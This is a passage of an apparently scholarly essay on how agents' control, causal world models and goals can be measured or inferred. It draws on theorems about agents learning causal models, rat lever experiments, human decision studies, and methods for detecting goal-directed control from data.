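Empowerment depends on the agent's sensors as well as its actuators. If a robot can push a box but has no sensor that registers where the box is, pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) states that influence counts only as far as the agent can observe it. This may be reasonable for a measure meant to guide the agent itself, but it is a poor way to measure the agent's effects on others, because a blindfolded driver can do just as much damage as one who can see. The reachable sets don't have this limitation, since Y can be anything. Empowerment also depends on what one chooses to count as the sensor. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor determines which parts of the future state the agent seeks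 to control.

Bits also do not measure importance. Suppose one setting of a valve never floods a town and the other floods it 1% of the time. The capacity of this channel is about 0.005 bits, a small fraction of a bedside lamp's, because floods are so rare under either setting that the outcome provides little information about the valve. Comparing the importance of the valve and the lamp requires a utility for each outcome.

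Empowerment also doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it with a measure of power based on how likely a person is to attain each of the goals they might have. They prove that an assistant that maximises a user's empowerment can choose an interface with many irrelevant options over one through which the user could attain every goal. For example, a panel that can put a screen into a thousand distinguishable patterns gives about 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a lamp switch, even if the user only wants light. In simulations of random one-step environments, the two measures were correlated, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

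An agent may have control without knowing how to use it. If somebody permanently reverses the wiring of a reliable switch, its capacity stays at 1 bit, because the two settings still have different results. But a person who doesn't know about the change will get the wrong result every time they use it. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and surroundings, from the agent's estimate of it, which depends on its model of the world. An agent that wrongly believes its switch is disconnected has 1 bit of empowerment but estimates that it has zero.

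## Whether capable agents need a model of interventions

An agent can know how to use a light switch with or without representing the light as the result of its own intervention. A parrot that presses the switch whenever the room gets dark behaves as if it knew what the switch does, but it may never represent the light this way. A woman who comes home and presses the switch may represent the light as something she brought about. On other evenings she takes a lit lamp as a sign that her husband is in, but tonight she doesn't, because she knows she lit it herself.

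We can make three separate claims about an agent: that its actions have effects, that it behaves as if it knew those effects, and that it represents them as results of intervening. Empowerment and the reachable sets concern only the effects. Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) describe a common view among psychologists that a successful agent needs causal representations that mirror the world's causal structure. Two recent theorems show that some kinds of competence do require causal information. It is harder to establish whether an agent represents its own actions as interventions, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on rats and people.

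### Agents that cope with changed environments

In the setting of Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, an agent observes some variables in its environment and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on the environment. Somebody then changes the environment and tells the agent what the change is, and the agent has to choose well without any practice in the new conditions. The theorem has three main premises:

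- The decision doesn't affect any variable in the environment that matters to the utility. Forecasting and diagnosis are typical cases.
- No single policy is best in every possible environment.
- The agent does well after every "local" intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule, for instance by setting it to a constant or swapping its two values. Doing well means achieving an expected utility within some amount δ, the regret, of the best possible.

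For almost all such problems, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of every variable that affects its utility, directly or through other variables. The model's graph and probabilities are exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak arrows may be missing. The exceptions have measure zero. In one, a variable affects how much the utility fluctuates but not its average, so no decision depends on that variable.

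The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Take the barometer model again, and suppose a harbour master has to decide whether to keep the harbour open. Staying open is worth 1 on a calm day and −4 in a storm, and closing is worth 0. An investigator knows these utilities and wants to find s, the probability of a storm when somebody pushes the barometer's needle to "low". The investigator describes a mixture: with probability q somebody pushes the needle, and with probability 1 − q somebody prevents the storm. Staying open is then worth

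q(1 − 5s) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 5qs.

A harbour master who chooses well keeps the harbour open until qs reaches 0.2. Since s is 0.31, this means closing it when q exceeds about 0.65. A harbour master who confused setting the needle with observing it would take s to be 0.72 and close when q exceeded about 0.28, closing the harbour needlessly on many calm days.

With the needle set to "normal", the investigator again finds the change at q = 0.65 and concludes that the needle has no effect on storms. When somebody sets the pressure itself to "low", the change comes at q = 0.25, so the probability of a storm is 0.8. For normal pressure, the investigator has to replace the prevented storm with a certain one, and the change at q ≈ 0.89 then gives a storm probability of 0.1. The probability p of low pressure must therefore be 0.3, since 0.31 = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). The general proof works backwards from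 the utility in the same way, one variable at a time. Richens and Everitt also applied the procedure to 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, and showed that it can recover the causal model from the decisions alone.

### What "learned" means in the theorem

Richens and Everitt say that the agent must have learned a causal model, meaning that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one. Anyone with the whole policy could use it to answer any question that the causal model answers. But in the proof, the investigator does the arithmetic and the agent only makes decisions. A harbour master with a printed table of the values of q at which to close the harbour would satisfy the premises without knowing what causes storms. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" is surprisingly ambiguous, and that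 even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

A table would soon become impractical, though. A variable with two values has four local interventions, including the one that leaves it unchanged, so 20 such variables have about a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures. To handle all of them with limited memory, an agent would need something more compact, and a causal model is the obvious candidate. This seems a good reason to expect such an agent to represent causes, but the argument rests on the memory limit and is not part of the theorem.

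The premise about changes is also very demanding because it covers changes that nobody could make, such as preventing a storm. A harbour master who was excellent in all real weather might not satisfy it. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned less complete causal knowledge.

For what an agent knows about its *own* interventions, the more important premise is that the decision doesn't affect the environment. Closing the harbour doesn't affect the weather, so the model the investigator recovers describes what happens when other people change things. Richens and Everitt thought the premise mainly simplified the proofs and could probably be dropped. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, reaches the same conclusion "even under mediation", meaning for decisions that affect the utility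 through the environment.

### Agents that succeed at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several sequences, and its "depth" is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate of each P = P(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

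√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The faulty lamp switch works three times out of four. If an agent is at least 90% as successful as possible on goals up to depth 101, we can estimate the switch's reliability from the agent's policy to within about 0.065. At depth 10,001, the error is at most about 0.0065. The bound shrinks as the depth n grows, for any shortfall δ below 1, so longer goals can compensate for poor performance.

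This proof also relies on finding the point where the agent's choice changes. Suppose the agent will try to turn the lamp on 20 times, starting from "off" each time. It can meet its goal either by succeeding at most r times or by succeeding more than r times, but its first move commits it to one of these. For r = 14, the best agent commits to more than 14 successes, which has a probability of about 0.62. For r = 15, it commits to at most 15 successes, which has a probability of about 0.59. An investigator who sees the choice change between r = 14 and r = 15 can infer that the switch works between about 72% and 77% of the time.

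Here the recovered model does describe the effects of the agent's own actions. But because the agent sees the whole state, observing an action and setting it give the same probabilities. Such an agent could therefore ignore the difference between the two and still satisfy every premise.

The two theorems also differ in how much causal knowledge they require of an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. It only needs to know how the two respond together to its actions. An agent that must cope with changes to either variable also has to know the direction of the effect.

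Richens and colleagues also tested agents that were less uniformly good, training them on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives.

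*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't see the whole state. For agents that choose at random, the result requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to decide between the two bets is always at least half as successful as the best agent, yet no world model can be recovered from its choices.

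The extension to hidden states holds even if all states look alike to the agent. After the first move, the agent can act at random, because random actions will sooner or later bring about all the required attempts and the goals have no deadline. Only the first move depends on knowledge of the environment. The goals concern the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. "Containing a world model" can therefore amount to little more than being good at a certain kind of bet. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying environment, and that a penalty for taking a long time might make the result false.

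### Narrow goals and habits

An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no model of interventions. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for goals it must reach right after its first action, we can't use its policy to narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability. Someone who wants light now should choose "on" if that is more likely than "off" to produce it, whether the switch works 60% of the time or 99%.

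Feedback can make a model unnecessary even when the goal takes longer. The routine that runs a heater until the thermometer shows 20 works in a room that warms by 4 degrees an hour and in one that warms by 2, so nobody could work out how powerful the heater is from the routine alone. Similarly, if training or evolution has given an agent a habit, a single policy that suits its one environment, neither theorem establishes what else the agent would have to know.

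Richens and colleagues stress that the proof requires an agent to succeed at only a small set of goals. But these are goals such as succeeding more than 15 times in 20, and an agent that is good at a task may still be bad at betting on its own results. An archer may hit the target nearly every time and still be a poor judge of whether she will do so more than 15 times in 20. The theorem applies to her only if she can also bet well on her results.

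Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They also describe a variant that comes closer to what the agent believes. If the agent has its own model, right or wrong, and does well as judged by that model instead of in the real environment, the same procedure recovers the agent's model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which is what we wanted to find out.

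A designer can build a representation of interventions into an artificial agent. For example, the planner in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* represents changes in its environment as interventions on a causal model and tracks the probability of each combination of state and change. Rats have no designer, so psychologists have to infer what they represent from their behavior.

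### Rats that make their own tone

The experiment with rats and a lever that Torresan and Baltieri discuss comes from *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues, 2006). During training, the rats had no lever. A light was followed by a tone on some occasions and by food on others, and a noise was paired directly with food. In the test, the experimenters put a lever in the chamber. For some rats, pressing it produced one of the two sounds. Other rats heard the sounds at the same times whatever they did (a yoked control). The experimenters counted how often each rat poked its nose into the place where food arrived.

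A rat that reasons causally should expect food less after a tone it has produced, because that tone is no evidence of the light. The noise goes directly with food, so the rat should expect food after it, whatever caused the noise.

The results fitted this pattern. Rats that produced the tone poked less than rats that only heard it (F(1, 21) = 5.12, p < 0.05). Whether rats produced the noise or only heard it made no reliable difference to how much they poked (F < 1). Rats that produced the tone also poked less than rats that produced the noise (F(1, 21) = 10.02, p < 0.01). F is the variation between groups relative to the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had the same effect. The evidence was borderline on the crucial question of whether producing a sound mattered more for the tone than for the noise (F(1, 21) = 4.31, p =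 0.05).

Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that rats can work out the results of interventions from what they have passively observed, and that existing associative theories can't explain this. Leising, Wong and colleagues explain in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats* that, on an associative theory, the link between tone and food should be the same whoever produces the tone.

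Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, offer a simpler explanation, called response competition. A rat can't press a lever and poke its nose into the food well at the same time. Rats whose presses produced the tone may have poked less because they were busy at the lever, not because they had inferred anything about the light.

The noise results partly answer this objection, because rats that produced the noise also had to press the lever, yet they poked as much as rats that only heard it. Response competition could still explain this if the noise, which was paired directly with food, drew rats to the food well more strongly than the other sound did, and strongly enough to overcome the pull of the lever. There is little support for that, since rats that only heard the sounds poked about equally often for both. But with so few rats, finding no difference is weak evidence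 that there is none. With the key interaction at p = 0.05, the results favour the causal explanation without ruling out response competition.

The critics can also appeal to Morgan's canon, the rule that one shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behaviour. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, discuss the rat experiments in light of this rule. Savanah, in *Can Rats Reason?*, explains that whether rats can reason seems to matter so much because inference implies having concepts, and some philosophers take rationality to be a sign of self-consciousness.

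### Acting and knowing that one intervenes

Even if the response-competition explanation is wrong and the rats did reason about causes, it wouldn't follow that they represented their presses as interventions. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Intervening to learn about effects of one's actions*, object that the 2006 study described the press as an intervention but treated it like any other possible cause of the tone.

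A small calculation bears this out. Suppose the light comes on at a tenth of all moments and always brings the tone, pressing the lever also always brings it, and nothing else does. If the rat hears the tone without having pressed, the probability of the light is 1. If it hears the tone just after pressing, ordinary conditioning on both events gives

P(light | tone, press) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1.

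Treating the tone as something the rat has set also gives 0.1. A rat would reach the right answer without any notion of intervening if it treated its own press as just another observed event, like a door opening, and took that event to explain the tone.

The two ways of reasoning lead to different predictions only if the press is evidence about the light. If something correlated with the light also made rats more likely to press, a rat that conditioned on its press would expect food more, while a rat that treated the press as an intervention would ignore the connection. An agent that conditions on its own actions deludes itself in the same circumstances. An experiment with this design would be a much better test of whether rats represent their presses as interventions.

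Bowers and Timberlake instead asked whether producing a signal by touching a lever changes what a rat learns about the signal. Theories of causal reasoning suggest that it should, since intervening is a good way to distinguish causes from correlations. Bowers and Timberlake found an effect, but not in the standard measures of goal-oriented behaviour.

Bowers and Timberlake also criticise Polack, McConnell and Miller (2013) for assuming that if an animal's responses change in line with its motivation, its behaviour is goal-directed, counts as intervention, and so indicates causal knowledge. This assumption settles by definition what the rat represents. A rat that stops pressing for something it no longer wants has shown that its behaviour depends on the outcome's value, but it might still not distinguish an outcome it produced from one it merely witnessed.

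### Whether people treat their choices as interventions

People can say what they think will happen if they act, which makes their representations easier to study. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, suggest that people deliberate by imagining that they intervene to bring about an option, then using a simplified causal model to work out what would follow.

In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009), Hagmayer and Sloman developed this into a theory that people use a causal model of their situation to decide, and conceive of their own choice as an intervention in it. They report four experiments in support. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind the scenario.

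This is good evidence that people use causal models, but their choices alone are weaker evidence about how they think about choosing. A participant who hears that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer might follow a simple rule, such as ignoring any correlation that a third factor explains, without thinking about interventions.

Asking for probabilities would be more informative. In the smoking lesion case, people who see their choice as an intervention should give themselves a 30% probability of having the lesion if they deliberately decide to smoke, rather than the 63% that applies to a stranger who smokes. Saito and Shimazaki, in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, read Hagmayer and Sloman's theory as implying that such inferences depend on the structure of the model but not on its numbers, such as base rates and the strengths of causes. People who reasoned this way would be right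 that smoking doesn't change the probability of the lesion, but they could be badly wrong about what that probability is.

### Learning to intervene by watching

The rats in the 2006 experiment had only watched during training, and the lever was new to them. Many artificial agents, including language models, also learn mainly from records of what others did. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone don't determine the effects of interventions. Richens and Everitt conclude that if the training data don't determine which variable causes which, no learning method can guarantee good decisions after every change without additional assumptions.

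But passive data may come from more than one environment. Suppose the records include a stormy season in which the pressure is low on 60% of days instead of 30%. The share of low readings rises from 32% to 59%. Suppose they also include a month with the worn barometer that is right only 60% of the time. The share of low readings is then 46%, but the pressure is still low on 30% of days. Because the readings changed with the pressure but the pressure didn't change with the barometer, someone who knows what changed in each period can infer the direction of causation without intervening.

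Passive data may also show other people intervening. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that a learner that never acts during training can pick up a strategy for discovering causes, then use it once it can act. For example, a learner might watch recordings from many houses, each with three switches, only one of which works the lamp. In each recording, a visitor tries the switches in turn and from then on uses the one that worked. The working switch differs from house to house, so the recordings don't show which one works in a new house. A learner that copies the visitors' method will still find it, because its own presses supply the interventional data about that house that the recordings lacked.

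This depends on whom the learner watches. If the recordings show residents who already know their own houses, each resident goes straight to the right switch. A learner that copies them will also go straight to a switch, but in a new house it will be right one time in three. The residents are more skilled than the visitors, but they never demonstrate how to find out which switch is the right one.

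*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* reports that purely passive learning works in several settings, particularly when explanations accompany the examples. However, the environments made simplifying assumptions, and whether agents could succeed without them in practice was an open question. Confounding remains a problem for passive learners, and according to the paper, agents that also get active training would probably develop more robust strategies.

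Testing how robust a passively learned model is requires changing the conditions that produced its data, because a model of mere correlations would also do well in the original conditions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) includes such a test, in which a model fitted to a two-agent navigation task also has to predict an adversarial version that reverses the coupling between the agents.

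## Why undisturbed behaviour can hide or mimic a goal

Someone who watches a system to find out its goal is also learning passively. A neighbour who sees smoke from a chimney on every cold evening will suppose that somebody in the house wants to be warm. That may well be right, but the neighbour has only seen what happens when nobody interferes, and a claim about a goal implies more than that. We can set out the argument in steps:

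1. To say that a system does A for the sake of Y implies something about what it would do if A no longer led to Y.
2. Undisturbed data determine at most the observational distribution of the recorded variables.
3. Models that share an observational distribution can disagree about what the system would do if A no longer led to Y.
4. So undisturbed data alone do not settle whether the system does A for the sake of Y.

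Data are "undisturbed" here if no investigator intervened while collecting them. The weather and other natural influences may vary as much as they like.

*A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) uses smoking to illustrate step 1. Cigarettes give a smoker both pleasure and lung damage. The smoker would quit if cigarettes stopped giving pleasure, but would carry on if they stopped damaging the lungs. Pleasure is therefore the end, and the damage is a side effect the smoker accepts. Compagno borrows the philosopher Andrew Woodfield's distinction between a movement directed to an end and one that merely happens to go towards it.

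The implied claim has to be about what a smoker would do after finding out that the cigarettes have changed, since one who doesn't know may go on smoking for a while. Even then, someone with two sufficient reasons to smoke would continue after losing one of them. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact wording. If someone would smoke just as much whatever effects cigarettes had, even knowing those effects, it would be odd to say that they smoked for pleasure.

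The causal hierarchy theorem gives a general reason to expect step 3, and we can also build the rival model directly. For any system, we can imagine a device that copies how the system's outputs depend on its inputs under present conditions, and follows that as a fixed rule whatever its outputs lead to. As long as conditions stay the same, the system and the device produce the same data.

### Regulation without correlation

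A system that achieves its goal can remove the evidence that it has one. Let W be the effect of the weather on a room's temperature, H the heating, and E a small fluctuation that is independent of the weather. With everything measured as a deviation from its average, the temperature is

T = W + H + E,

where W has variance 1 and E has variance 0.01. One more unit of heating always makes the room one unit warmer. Now suppose that somebody adjusts the heating to cancel the weather exactly, so H = −W. Then T = E, which is independent of the heating, so the correlation between heating and temperature is zero. An investigator who compared days of heavy and light heating would find the same average temperature on both. It would be easy to conclude that the heating doesn't work, or that whoever runs it has something other than temperature in mind.

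If the heating cancels only nine tenths of the weather's effect, H = −0.9W and T = 0.1W + E. The covariance of H and T is −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09, and their standard deviations are 0.9 and √0.02 ≈ 0.141, so their correlation is −0.09 / (0.9 × 0.141) ≈ −0.71. Heating seems to cool the room because the coldest days have the most heating and are still slightly colder indoors.

| Heating rule | Standard deviation of T | Correlation of H and T | Correlation of H and W |
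|---|---|---|---|
| H = −0.5W | 0.51 | −0.98 | −1 |
| H = −0.9W | 0.14 | −0.71 | −1 |
| H = −W | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| H = −1.1W | 0.14 | +0.71 | −1 |

The weather is a confounder, but we can't adjust for it under these rules because days with the same weather always have the same heating, which leaves nothing to compare. If the occupant were a little careless, and the heating varied randomly around −W with variance 0.01, the temperature would rise one for one with the heating among days with the same weather.

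Exact cancellation looks like a coincidence that an investigator could safely ignore. Many methods for inferring causes from data do ignore it, by assuming "Faithfulness": two variables are uncorrelated, overall or given other variables, only if the causal graph implies that they must be. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems violate this assumption systematically. By a control system he means something that draws on a source of energy to hold a quantity near a reference value, whatever else influences that quantity. His simplest example follows two equations:

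dO/dt = k(R − P),

P = O + D.

P is the quantity the controller senses, R is the reference value, O is the controller's output, and D is everything else that affects P. The controller raises O while P is below R and lowers O while P is above R, at a speed set by k.

Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds of this system with R fixed at 0 and D varying smoothly at random. The correlation between O and P was 0.002, although each directly affects the other, and the correlation between D and P was 0.043, although D directly affects P. He treats correlations below about 0.05 in magnitude in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. O and D, which have no direct connection, had a correlation of −0.999.

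The near-zero correlation between O and P doesn't depend on careful tuning. With R at 0, the first equation makes P equal to −1/k times the rate of change of O. The correlation therefore depends on the average of O × dO/dt, the rate of change of ½O². Over any period in which the output ends where it began, this average is zero, whatever the value of k. In the heating example, by contrast, changing the rule from −W to −0.9W moved the correlation from 0 to −0.71.

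A detailed record over time would help, since P is exactly proportional to the *rate of change* of O. Kennaway accepts this for a similar case, the voltage and current of a capacitor, where measurements reveal the connection only if they are taken close together in time. In a good controller, though, P varies so little that small errors can obscure the variation. When Kennaway left a tenth of the variance of D unmeasured, the correlation between P and the sum of O and the measured part of D fell from 1 to 0.13.

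A perfect correlation between heating and weather doesn't establish what the heating is for, either. Suppose E is only an error in the investigator's own thermometer. One house has a thermostat in the room, which keeps the true temperature constant. Another has a sensor on the outside wall and a factory-set rule, H = −W, with no information about the room. The two houses produce identical records of weather, heating and temperature. If somebody disconnected the radiators in cold weather, the thermostat would keep turning its heater up because the room would stay cold. The heater with the outdoor sensor would run as before.

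### Disturbing a quantity to see whether something defends it

A gentler way to distinguish the two houses is to add another source of heat. If guests warm the room by two units, the thermostat reduces the heating by two, but the outdoor sensor doesn't respond, so the room in that house gets warmer. The psychologist William Powers generalised this into the test for the controlled variable. An investigator guesses that a system is keeping some quantity steady, disturbs that quantity, and checks whether it changes much less than it would if nothing opposed the disturbance. If so, the investigator looks for what is opposing it, then checks that the system can sense the quantity.

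*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes experiments in which a person moves a handle to control a cursor on a screen. The cursor's position is the sum of the handle's position and a slowly varying random number that the person can't see. When asked to keep the cursor still, a practised participant moves the handle so that it almost exactly cancels the hidden number. The correlation between the handle's position and the hidden number is normally above 0.99 in magnitude, while the cursor's correlation with either is normally below 0.1. Yet the cursor is the participant's only source of information about the hidden number. A researcher who used correlations to look for the causes of the handle movements would therefore rule out the cursor, even though the participant was responding to it.

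In a later experiment the screen has four cursors, each with its own random disturbance, and the participant chooses one to hold steady. The handle moves all four, two in one direction and two in the other, so watching it doesn't reveal which one the participant chose. Powers calculates how much each cursor would vary if the handle movements were unrelated to that cursor's disturbance, and compares this with how much it does vary. In the heating example with H = −W, the expected variance of the temperature would be 1 + 1 + 0.01 = 2.01, and the actual variance is 0.01. His score for this comparison is zero for a quantity nobody controls and negative for one that is steadier than expected. A controlled cursor typically scores between −4 and −9. The others score between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute ones.

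Both the thermostat and the outdoor sensor make the temperature steadier than expected, so this comparison alone would not distinguish them, but the check on sensing does. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the participant lost control of it, while covering the other cursors made no difference. Likewise, covering the thermostat in the room would disrupt the heating in the house that relies on it, but not in the house that uses the outdoor sensor.

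The check also excludes things that stay put for simpler reasons. A nailed-down plank moves much less than expected when somebody pushes it, but Kennaway does not count the nail as a control system because it uses no energy to hold the plank in place. He also contrasts controllers with a ball in a bowl. Under a steady push, the ball settles partway up the side, where gravity balances the push, whereas the controller in his first example brings its quantity all the way back to the reference value. The difference would be hard to measure in a steep enough bowl, but the ball would still have no sensor to cover.

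A negative result rules out only the quantities the investigator tested. Powers asked participants to hold constant some aspect of the display other than a single cursor's position. Some kept two cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down. Others kept three cursors in a straight line. Powers counts at least 16 aspects that a person could control with one handle. Somebody who tested only the four cursors' positions would find that the participant controlled none of them, and might mistake purposeful movements for random ones.

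The test can also reveal how much of something a system aims for. Powers applies it to an animal that gets a food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If the animal keeps its food at a rate q* and receives free pellets at a rate d, it should press at the rate n(q* − d). For instance, an animal that wants 3 pellets a minute and has to press 10 times for each should press 30 times a minute. With 1 free pellet a minute it should press 20 times, and with 3 it should stop. Powers says this agrees with observation. Without the free pellets, we would see only the 30 presses a minute, which could equally come from an animal that presses as fast as it can.

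An investigator can also read too much into a regular response. When a bug crosses in front of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head, the bird's head follows it exactly. The precise relation between the two movements comes from geometry, because any bird that keeps the bug's image in the centre of its eye has to turn its head by that amount. Powers calls it a behavioural illusion to mistake this relation for a fact about the bird's nervous system. The record shows what the bird's surroundings require it to do to keep the image centred, but very little about how it does so.

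All these disturbances are weaker than Pearl's do(X = x). Kennaway points out that it is hard to set a quantity that something else is controlling. If someone puts a candle next to a thermostat, the thermostat turns the furnace down and the rest of the room gets colder. An investigator who hadn't found the thermostat might try to work out how the furnace detects candles. To set the temperature regardless of the thermostat, the investigator would have to overpower the heating, and the system may not behave typically under those conditions. Powers's test avoids this problem because it only needs a disturbance that the controller can handle.

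### A rock that fits a pipe

Behaviour can also look purposeful when there is no purpose. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

The rock and a valve that closes as far as it needs to whenever it detects a flow both produce a record of zero flow while the pipe stays the same. The obstruction and the flow never vary, so there isn't even a correlation to interpret. If the pipe were widened, it would leak around the rock, whereas the valve would close further to stop the flow.

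Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise a definition of agency that Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. That definition counts a system as an agent if naming an objective that it optimises makes its behaviour shorter to describe. Because the definition depends only on what the system actually does, it may count the rock as an agent. It also works poorly for simple systems, such as one with only two possible outputs, because the description of their behaviour is already about as short as it can be and naming an objective can't shorten it.

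Undisturbed data can sometimes be strong evidence of a goal, because a perfect fit is unlikely to be an accident. Suppose that one rock in a thousand would fit the pipe exactly, that a person who wanted to block it would certainly choose one that did, and that the probability of such a person having been there was 1% before anyone measured the rock. The fit raises that probability to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91. But the 1% and the one in a thousand don't come from watching this rock, and the goal would belong to the person who put it there.

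### An agent as an unexpected dependence

The evidence about the rock became useful only with some background knowledge. The most serious attempt to answer the argument with such knowledge is *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026). It assumes that the investigator knows what the system's causal graph would be without an agent's interference. An agent may then be detectable in undisturbed data, because its actions can create a dependence between two variables that should be independent according to the graph.

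The example is a house with three variables: the weather W, the heater H and the room temperature T. The weather and the heater both affect the temperature but not each other, so the graph is W → T ← H. If the background terms are independent, the weather and the heater should be independent too. But if the records show the heater on whenever the weather is bad, and the room always warm, somebody is probably turning the heater on in response to the cold.

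It isn't obvious how to put this person into a causal model. An arrow from temperature back to the heater would create a cycle, which standard models exclude. One could separate the temperature before the action from the temperature after it, but that requires records at several times. Compagno and Zennaro instead define an "intentional intervention", written do⋆(X⋆ = f(y)). X is the variable that the agent sets, Y is an effect of X that the agent cares about, and f is the agent's rule. The operation has two steps:

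- Make a second copy of the model, with the same background variables. The original describes what would have happened without the agent, and the copy, whose variables have stars, describes what did happen.
- In the copy, replace the equation for X⋆ with f(Y), where Y is the value from the original.

The result is called a "structural final model", after Aristotle's final causes, the ends that things serve. The agent in effect works out what Y would be if it did nothing, and sets X⋆ accordingly. Arrows run from the original to the copy but never back, so there is no cycle. Pearl's framework uses similar twin models for counterfactuals, but its data come from the unaltered system and the altered one is hypothetical. In a structural final model these roles are swapped, because the investigator observes only the starred variables, which belong to the altered system.

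In the heater example, the agent's rule is to turn the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold. The model then has a path between the observed heater and the observed weather:

H⋆ ← T ← W ← U_W → W⋆.

The background variable U_W determines the weather in both the original and the copy. It therefore affects the observed weather directly, and affects the observed heater through the temperature the room would have had. This common cause makes the observed weather and the observed heater dependent, even though the original graph has no arrow from the weather to the heater.

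Compagno and Zennaro test the idea on 10,000 simulated cases. Without an agent, the weather is good half the time and the heater is on half the time, independently. The agent then turns the heater on if the untouched temperature is low, and off otherwise. There are four equally common cases:

| Weather | Heater, untouched | Room, untouched | Heater, set by agent | Room, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
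| bad | off | cold | on | warm |
| bad | on | warm | off | cold |
| good | off | warm | off | warm |
| good | on | hot | off | warm |

The observed heater is on in half of the cases with bad weather and never on in good weather, so its correlation with the weather is about −0.58. A standard statistical test detects this dependence easily. In the second row, though, the agent turns off a heater that would have kept the room warm, so the room is cold as often as it would have been with no agent. The definition allows this because it doesn't require an agent to be rational. If the heater stays off unless somebody turns it on, only the first and third rows occur, and the room is always warm.

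This method works well precisely when the correlation between heating and temperature is uninformative. In Kennaway's simulation, the controller's output was almost perfectly correlated with a disturbance that had no direct effect on it. Kennaway's concern is that this pattern can mislead anyone who tries to infer the graph from the data. Compagno and Zennaro already have the graph of the untouched system, so they can treat the same pattern as a sign of an agent.

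### What the reply assumes

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal graph of the system, so its actions can have the effects it intends. They also assume that it acts much faster than the background conditions change, which is why the two copies can share their background variables. If the weather changed completely between the agent's decision and its effect, the heater would no longer match the weather. Finally, they assume that the graph has no cycles, that the background terms are independent, and that the agent sets one variable for the sake of one other.

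Even then, some agents create no unexpected dependence. An agent that sets the heater at random creates none, though it may change how often the heater is on. An agent that always chooses the setting the heater would have had anyway is undetectable in principle. Compagno and Zennaro compare this to a philosophers' puzzle about how a numb arm dropping differs from a person lowering their arm at exactly the same speed. They therefore say an unexpected dependence is enough to indicate an agent, but do not treat its absence as proof that there is no agent.

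Inferring an agent depends mainly on the assumption that the investigator has the right graph. Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge that somebody who finds the weather and the heater dependent can either conclude that the graph is wrong and add an arrow between them, or keep the graph and infer an agent. In the house with the outdoor sensor, the graph is wrong because the weather does affect the heater. A hidden common cause would also make the two dependent, as when a timer runs the heating in winter.

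These explanations can fit the data equally well. If the heater is off by default, the room's temperature when nobody touches the heater depends only on the weather. The rules "turn it on if the room would be cold" and "turn it on if the weather is bad" then give the same setting every day. Compagno and Zennaro argue that an agent who wants to be warm uses the weather only to estimate how cold the room would get. This difference doesn't show up in the records until something other than the weather warms the room, as the guests did.

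An investigator could have good grounds for trusting the graph. Perhaps the weather and the heater were independent for years, until a new tenant moved in. The graph was then right about the old system, and the new dependence is good evidence that something now connects the heater to the weather. But the tenant may have installed an outdoor sensor and never touched the heating again. To conclude that the connection is an agent acting for the sake of warmth, the investigator has to exclude the other possibilities, and can't do that from the records. The reply is therefore compatible with the original argument, which was about what undisturbed data establish on their own.

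### Finding the intended effect

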